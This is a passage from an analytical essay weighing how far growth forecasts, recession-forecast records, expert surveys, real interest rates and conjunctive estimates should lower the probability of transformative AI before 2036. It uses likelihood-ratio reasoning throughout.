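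Regression to the mean is a good reason to doubt forecasts that a short boom will last for decades. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a boom will start, because countries in the same data also moved from slow growth to fast growth.

Economists foresaw one recent growth explosion, in Guyana. Its economy grew by less than 5% a year from 2015 to 2018, and its national accounts showed no sign of a coming boom. But ExxonMobil had found enormous oil fields off the coast and planned to start production around the end of 2019. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 86% for 2020, and the economy grew by about 43% despite the pandemic. The IMF overestimated the size of the break but foresaw it because it based its forecast on the expected oil production rather than on past growth. Guyana's boom doesn't show how fast the world economy could grow, because the country has fewer than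 a million people and could sell its oil to the rest of the world.

### Recessions as a better-measured comparison

Three American productivity breaks and a handful of historical cases are a small sample. Recessions are far more common, and economists have kept good records of their forecasts. Prakash Loungani (2001) studied consensus forecasts of growth in the 1990s and concluded that "the record of failure to predict recessions is virtually unblemished". Forecasters had predicted only two of 60 recessions a year ahead.

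Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Loungani extended the study in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), which covers 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Of 153 recessions, the consensus had predicted only five by April of the year before. Official forecasts were almost identical to private ones and missed the same recessions. Forecasters also missed strong booms, which suggests that they are reluctant to predict growth far from normal in either direction.

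Market commentators may do little better. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks and found that only 16% named the event that later moved markets. The comparison with economists is loose, because naming an event is harder than forecasting a growth rate.

Missed recessions are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem. A consensus forecast is a single growth rate, so an economist who sees a 30% chance of recession will usually still forecast positive growth, and will appear to have missed the recession if it comes. The record shows that economists seldom make a recession their central forecast, but not that they underestimate the probability of recessions or growth explosions.

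Recessions also differ from growth breaks in ways that affect how predictable they are. Central banks try to prevent recessions they foresee, so the ones that happen tend to be those nobody foresaw. Nobody would cut short a productivity boom merely because economists had predicted it. A financial panic can start a recession within weeks, whereas a technology usually spreads over years, giving economists time to study it. But economists have hundreds of recessions to learn from and no case of 30% global growth.

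### Why "no break" is usually a good forecast

The 63 countries that An and colleagues studied were in recession about one year in ten, so someone who always predicted growth would have been right about 90% of the time without knowing any economics. Forecasters who stay close to the recent trend are being sensible for the same reason. A forecaster who predicted a break in growth every few years would have a much worse record.

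The reliability of a forecast that growth will not break depends on the horizon and on the size of the break. A forecaster who predicted every year from 1947 to 2016 that US trend productivity growth would not change in the next nine years would have been wrong in 27 of those 70 years, because each of the three breaks falls within the period covered by nine forecasts. A forecast that growth would stay below 30% a year would have been right every time.

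Those 70 successes are much weaker evidence than they seem, because the nine-year periods overlap. Only about eight non-overlapping periods fit into the years since 1947. If each had carried a 10% chance of explosive growth, the chance of seeing none would still have been 43%. Going back to 1870 gives about seventeen periods and lowers that figure to 17%. No one in those earlier periods had AI systems that could do research, so we cannot tell from the past record alone whether the next nine years carry a higher risk.

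### How uncertain economists say they are

Economists who study the very long run admit to a lot of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (2018), Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and Nordhaus combined a survey of growth experts with statistical forecasts. Their median forecast was that world output per person would grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Growth one standard deviation below the median, at 1.0% a year, would make people in 2100 about two and a half times as rich as in 2010, while growth one standard deviation above it, at 3.2%, would make them about seventeen times as rich.

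Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson (2022) reached a similar view from historical data alone. They fitted a model to income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and used data from all the countries to forecast each one. This narrowed the forecast ranges, but the hundred-year forecasts were still very uncertain.

Even these wide intervals imply that explosive growth is unlikely. Ten years of 30% growth and eighty years of 2% growth average about 4.8% a year. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, Christensen and colleagues' figures imply a less than 1% chance of an average that high. But that number depends almost entirely on the curve the statistician chooses. Experts can say fairly reliably what they consider a low or a high outcome, but their answers don't determine the chance of something far outside that range. Müller and colleagues' model cannot assign much probability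 to explosive growth either, because its data contain no such growth.

### What forecasters expect AI to do to growth

The most detailed forecasts of AI's effect on growth come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela, Halperin, Trammell and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, and 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Participants forecast American GDP growth, first without assuming any particular pace of AI progress and then assuming rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

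| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | Economists | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 4.0% | 5.3% |

The economists expected growth of only 3.5% two decades after machines had overtaken people at most work. They most often attributed this to slow adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

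The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance of being the closest description of AI in 2030, and the superforecasters gave it 12.6%. AI in that scenario would meet, or come close to meeting, Karnofsky's list of capabilities. So these economists expect ordinary growth, but also give a more than 10% chance that something like transformative AI, defined by what it can do, will exist several years before 2036.

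Medians leave out the less likely outcomes, which matter most here. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' uncertainty and their disagreements, the 10th to 90th percentile range of growth forecasts for 2025–2029 was 0.7% to 4.6%. Assuming rapid progress, it was 1.2% to 6.4%, and the upper end rose to 8.4% for the late 2040s. Growth of 30% is far above all of these ranges, but the survey did not ask about 2030 to 2035, when most people who expect explosive growth before 2036 think it would happen. The sample is also small. The survey team contacted 4,866 experts, but only two economists in the final sample came from its list of especially well-known ones.

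Moll and Imas (2026) make a stronger claim in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. They write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue, but they doubt that it will raise GDP quickly.

Ben Moll has bet that American GDP per person will not rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). He will pay $80,000 if it does and receive $20,000 if it does not. Robin Hanson has joined Moll's side, and the philosopher Will MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have taken the other.

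The bet breaks even at a probability of 20%, so Moll's estimate is probably below that, though not necessarily below 10%. MacAskill and Patel presumably think the chance is higher than 20%, especially as $80,000 would be worth less to them in a much richer world. The United States grew this fast when it mobilised for the Second World War. Real GDP rose by about 18% in 1941 and 19% in 1942, though the economy then had many unemployed workers to employ.

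Economists and people in the AI industry still disagree strongly about AI. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that they start from different beliefs, since they failed to converge even when they had incentives to find common ground. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less from different views of how fast AI would improve. If so, further AI progress will not resolve the disagreement until its effects on output are visible.

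### Forecasts of AI capabilities and their record

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are very different. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 on artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these two median probabilities gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039.

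The panel also forecast AI's impact on society by 2040, using a scale with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined chance of 35%, and superforecasters gave them about 32%. Those levels are close to the rough definition of transformative AI, although the date is a few years later and the question was not about GDP. Nine months earlier, both groups had expected a smaller impact.

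Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but the score reached 94% by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these problems, about the equations of fluid flow.

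Revenue also grew faster than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd may have been too optimistic, since his median forecast for revenue from the most advanced AI was $225 billion.

Todd argued in a March 2025 article that artificial general intelligence might well arrive by 2030, so he has a stake in the result. He also had few questions to score, and errors on them tend to be correlated, because a forecaster who underestimates the general pace of AI will guess too low on nearly every benchmark. Still, the errors are large, and Todd reports his own as well.

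The cautious forecasters have been right about growth so far. Most of them expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds no such effect. AI can therefore improve much faster than forecasters expect while the economy grows about as they predicted, at least for 18 months. Economists' forecasts of growth after AI outperforms people at most work are still untested.

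## How far can this evidence lower a probability?

The economists' forecasts, the growth record and the bond market all give some reason to lower an estimate of the probability of transformative AI before 2036. How much to lower it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if transformative AI won't arrive by then than if it will. A forecaster divides their odds by that ratio, so going from 20% (odds of 1:4) to 10% (1:9) takes a ratio of 9/4.

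| Starting probability | Ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.3 |
| 30% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 9 |

The starting probability has to be what the forecaster would believe without any economic data. Most people who say 20% in late 2026 already know that growth is ordinary, so lowering their estimate for that reason would count the same fact twice.

### A calculation for each kind of evidence

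Suppose that ordinary productivity figures in 2026 are 80% likely if transformative AI is coming before 2036 and 95% likely if it isn't. The ratio is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, which lowers an initial 20% probability of transformative AI before 2036 to 17%. The 80% reflects a belief that AI can improve for years before output per hour responds. Someone who expects a long, visible build-up might choose 50% instead, which gives a ratio of 1.9 and a final probability of 12%.

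People disagree about the likelihood ratio because they expect different kinds of transformation. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will cause extinction, as expecting growth to stay ordinary until everyone suddenly dies. On his view, ordinary productivity is as likely with transformative AI as without it, so the ratio is exactly one. Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade. Ordinary growth figures for 2026 are only weak evidence against that forecast, but ordinary figures for 2029 would be strong evidence against it.

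For Nordhaus's singularity tests, the likelihood ratio depends on how much of the probability of transformative AI before 2036 comes from sudden routes, which the tests would miss. The ratio is 1.1 if sudden routes account for 90% of that probability, and 2 if they account for half.

Using real interest rates as evidence requires two judgments. The first is how likely investors would be to give transformative AI at least a 50% chance nine years before it arrived. (A 10% chance would hardly move yields.) The second is how likely that belief would be to raise yields visibly, given the mechanisms that might lower them. A forecaster who doubts the market might say 15% and two thirds, in which case yields would look ordinary 90% of the time even with transformative AI on its way. A forecaster who trusts the market might say 60% and 90%, which lowers that figure to 46%. If both also allow a 5%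 chance that investors become convinced by mistake, ordinary yields are about 1.1 times as likely without transformative AI on its way as with it for the first forecaster, and about 2.1 times as likely for the second.

| Evidence | Ratio, little weight on the data | 20% becomes | Ratio, much weight on the data | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity figures | 1.2 | 17% | 1.9 | 12% |
| Singularity tests | 1.1 | 18% | 2.0 | 11% |
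| Real interest rates | 1.1 | 19% | 2.1 | 11% |

None of the six ratios is enough on its own to lower a forecaster's probability from 20% to below 10%. The ratio in the last row also depends on treating today's yields as ordinary. Someone could argue that the rise in real yields since 2022 is slightly more likely if transformative AI is coming. In that case, the ratio would be below one and the evidence would raise the probability.

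### Investors read the productivity figures too

Multiplying the three larger ratios would give 7.9, enough to lower a probability of 30% to 5%, but this isn't valid because the three kinds of evidence aren't independent, even once we know whether transformative AI is coming. A sudden arrival would leave all three looking ordinary beforehand, and investors form their views partly from the same growth and productivity figures.

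*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses an example from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock to illustrate the general problem. Agreement among ten advisers should make us much more confident if each has an independent source, but the other nine add nothing to the first if they are all clones with the same information.

For example, suppose half the probability of transformative AI lies in gradual routes and half in sudden ones. The singularity tests would always detect it on a gradual route and never on a sudden one. Productivity would look ordinary 5% of the time on a gradual route and 95% of the time on a sudden one. Investors would be convinced 90% of the time on a gradual route and 30% of the time on a sudden one. The averages across both routes are the inputs that produced the larger ratios in the table.

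But negative tests leave only the sudden routes, where the other two kinds of evidence are much weaker. If transformative AI is coming, the probability that all three kinds look ordinary is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.73, or about 35%, where 0.73 is the chance that yields look ordinary on a sudden route. Without transformative AI, the probability is about 91%. The combined ratio is therefore 2.6, a third of the result from multiplying the separate ratios.

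| How the evidence is combined | Ratio | From 20% | From 30% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ratios, multiplied | 1.4 | 15% | 23% | 41% |
| Larger ratios, multiplied | 7.9 | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| Larger ratios, allowing for overlap | 2.6 | 9% | 14% | 28% |

Economists' forecasts also overlap with the other evidence, since the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed relied partly on historical base rates. A forecaster who has already lowered an estimate because growth has been steady for a century should lower it only a little further on learning that economists expect steady growth for the same reason.

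### Adopting the market's belief or updating on it

A forecaster can adopt the market's belief, replacing their own probability with the one prices imply, or update on prices as evidence to weigh against everything else they know. Suppose a forecaster would otherwise say 30% and somehow learns that investors believe 5%. Adopting the investors' belief gives 5%, while updating with a likelihood ratio of 2.1 gives 17%. Averaging the two probabilities gives less than 10% only if the investors' figure gets more than four fifths of the weight.

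Chow and colleagues allow for both approaches. They write that if markets aren't forecasting short timelines, one reasonable response is not to forecast them either. But they also call their argument "only one model among a mixture of models", and four fifths is a lot of weight to give one model.

It is also unclear what probability investors assign to transformative AI before 2036. Simple readings of the ten-year real yield imply anything from 2% to 22%, so some people who adopted investors' probability would end up above 10%. Lowering that probability further because productivity growth has been ordinary would count the same evidence twice, since investors have already seen the productivity figures.

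### The estimate of less than one percent

The best-known estimate far below 10% comes from Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who wrote it for a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest. They asked whether, by 2043, AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at or below human cost, which they set at $25 an hour. Their definition is based on capability, and their deadline is later than 2036. They divided the path to such AI into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones succeed.

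| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Get running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Massively expand production of chips and power | 46% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% |
| Avoid delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% |
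| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by a severe depression | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get 0.4% by multiplying probabilities without using interest rates, so their answer would have been the same if real rates had been 5%. They discuss investors in a late appendix, where they cite real rates of 1.2% and 1.6% and call low rates and normal asset prices "weak" evidence.

In comments on the paper's contest and related essays, Sanders defended the market evidence as "some form of evidence", but conceded that it wasn't conclusive, since investors had recently mispriced Nvidia and other chip makers. He preferred to look at what AI companies were doing. He reasoned that a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the value from doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth something like $10 trillion to them, and he saw no spending or hiring on that scale. This argument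 is much weaker now that five technology companies are on course to make about $800 billion in capital investments in 2026 alone.

The 0.4% is very sensitive to its inputs. Halving each step's chance of failure, so that a 60% chance of success becomes 80% and a 16% chance becomes 58%, raises the product thirtyfold to 12%. Sanders argued that the low total comes from being uncertain about every step. But modest doubts about ten steps compound into near-certainty that at least one will fail, and a small bias shared by all ten estimates compounds in the same way.

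In the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called the structure "unnecessarily conjunctive" because strength in one area can compensate for weakness in another. Better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and smarter AI can make do with worse robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring each of the five to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 when the right answer is 1 in 2. Sanders replied that the probabilities are conditional, so later steps already take account of earlier success. Christiano didn't think this answered his objection, because most of the steps only make AGI harder or easier, and a war that delays AI by three years doesn't make it impossible.

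The list also includes five events that could derail AI but none that could speed it up. One commenter suggested adding an international race, an expensive early AGI that makes key breakthroughs, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance of bringing about transformative AI in time raises the total probability to about 14%, and even 1% each raises it above 3%. Sanders called including such events "very reasonable" and agreed that it produces much higher numbers.

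A participant in the same discussion pointed out that multiplying steps works fairly well for conversion funnels, in which a company estimates how many website visitors will buy something. The company can measure every step on thousands of customers, but nobody can measure how often a civilization invents AGI and then fails to make enough chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get 41% for 2100 from the same method, so they doubt that AGI will come soon far more than they doubt that it is possible.

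### What has happened to the difficult steps

Self-driving cars were an important example for the second step. Sanders wrote in the discussion that despite massive investment, they were learning more slowly than human teenagers, because AI that has to learn from the real world can't practice millions of times overnight. Fortune reported that by November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, and the company's analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. California had just barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. The cars took many years to get this far, as Sanders would have expected, but they are no longer evidence that AI fails when it has to learn from the real world.

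The third step, at 16%, lowers the total the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based it on how much computing the human brain does. They thought that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which also started from the brain, was far too optimistic about how much computing AI would need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of Cotra's disputed assumptions held up against her critics, but that her date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Her forecast was therefore probably too pessimistic. This doesn't establish the cost of running a system that can do nearly every job, since no such system exists.

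Investment in chips and power has been large enough that 46% looks low for the fifth step, and none of the five derailments has stopped progress so far. The paper's best remaining support is that AI still struggles with complicated real-world work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experiments in which AI managers run a real cafe and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It treats the gap between tidy and messy tasks as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

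### The best case for a figure below ten percent

A better argument for a low probability starts from the growth definition. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI can replace most human labor by 2032 and, if it can, a 20% chance that explosive growth follows before 2036. Multiplying these gives 8%. Neither number is unreasonable. Erdil and Besiroglu, whom Karger and colleagues place among the most optimistic economists of AI, give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if such AI is developed, and the chance of it within three or four years has to be lower. However, the growth definition also counts extinction, and a separate 3% chance of that would raise the total to 11%.

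The 20% depends on bottlenecks. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes how slow innovation in one sector can hold back every sector that relies on it. Power plants take years to build, and companies take years to reorganize. AI research may also have a bottleneck, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, computing power and researchers are substitutes, so millions of AI researchers could speed up progress even without many more chips. In a version that accounts for the growing size of state-of-the-art models, the two are complements, so a shortage of chips would hold the researchers back. A forecaster can't get a firm probability from these opposite results.

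The rest of the case is that world growth has never come close to 30% a year. Sanders argues, in a debate about extinction risk, that people who predict an imminent break with precedent carry the burden of proof. That seems fair, but the size of the burden depends on how we count the precedents. Growth has changed fundamentally about twice in 12,000 years, with farming and with industry, which implies about a 0.15% chance of another such change in any nine years. Counting one such change since 1750 gives about 3%. Neither estimate accounts for the large share of all research that people have done in recent decades.

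Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, shows how little a record of failure contributes to numbers like these. In the simplest version of his method, researchers have a 1 in X chance of building AGI in the first year they try. After n years of failure, the chance that they succeed in the next m years is

m / (X + n + m − 1)

With X at 300 and 65 years of failure up to 2020, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4.2%. Without those failures, it would be 5.1%, so the estimate is low almost entirely because X was set at 300. Davidson concludes that an estimate below about 5% would mostly reflect an expectation, before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors* explains that Davidson's central figure doubles from 4% to 8% if each 1% increase in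 total research effort counts as one attempt. Counting attempts by growth in computing power raises it to 15%.

With a ratio of 2.6, economic data can move a forecaster from above 10% to below it only if they start between 10% and about 22%. A forecaster who starts at 8% is already below 10%, and one who starts at 30% stays above it. With the smaller ratio of 1.4, the range of starting points narrows to between 10% and 14%.
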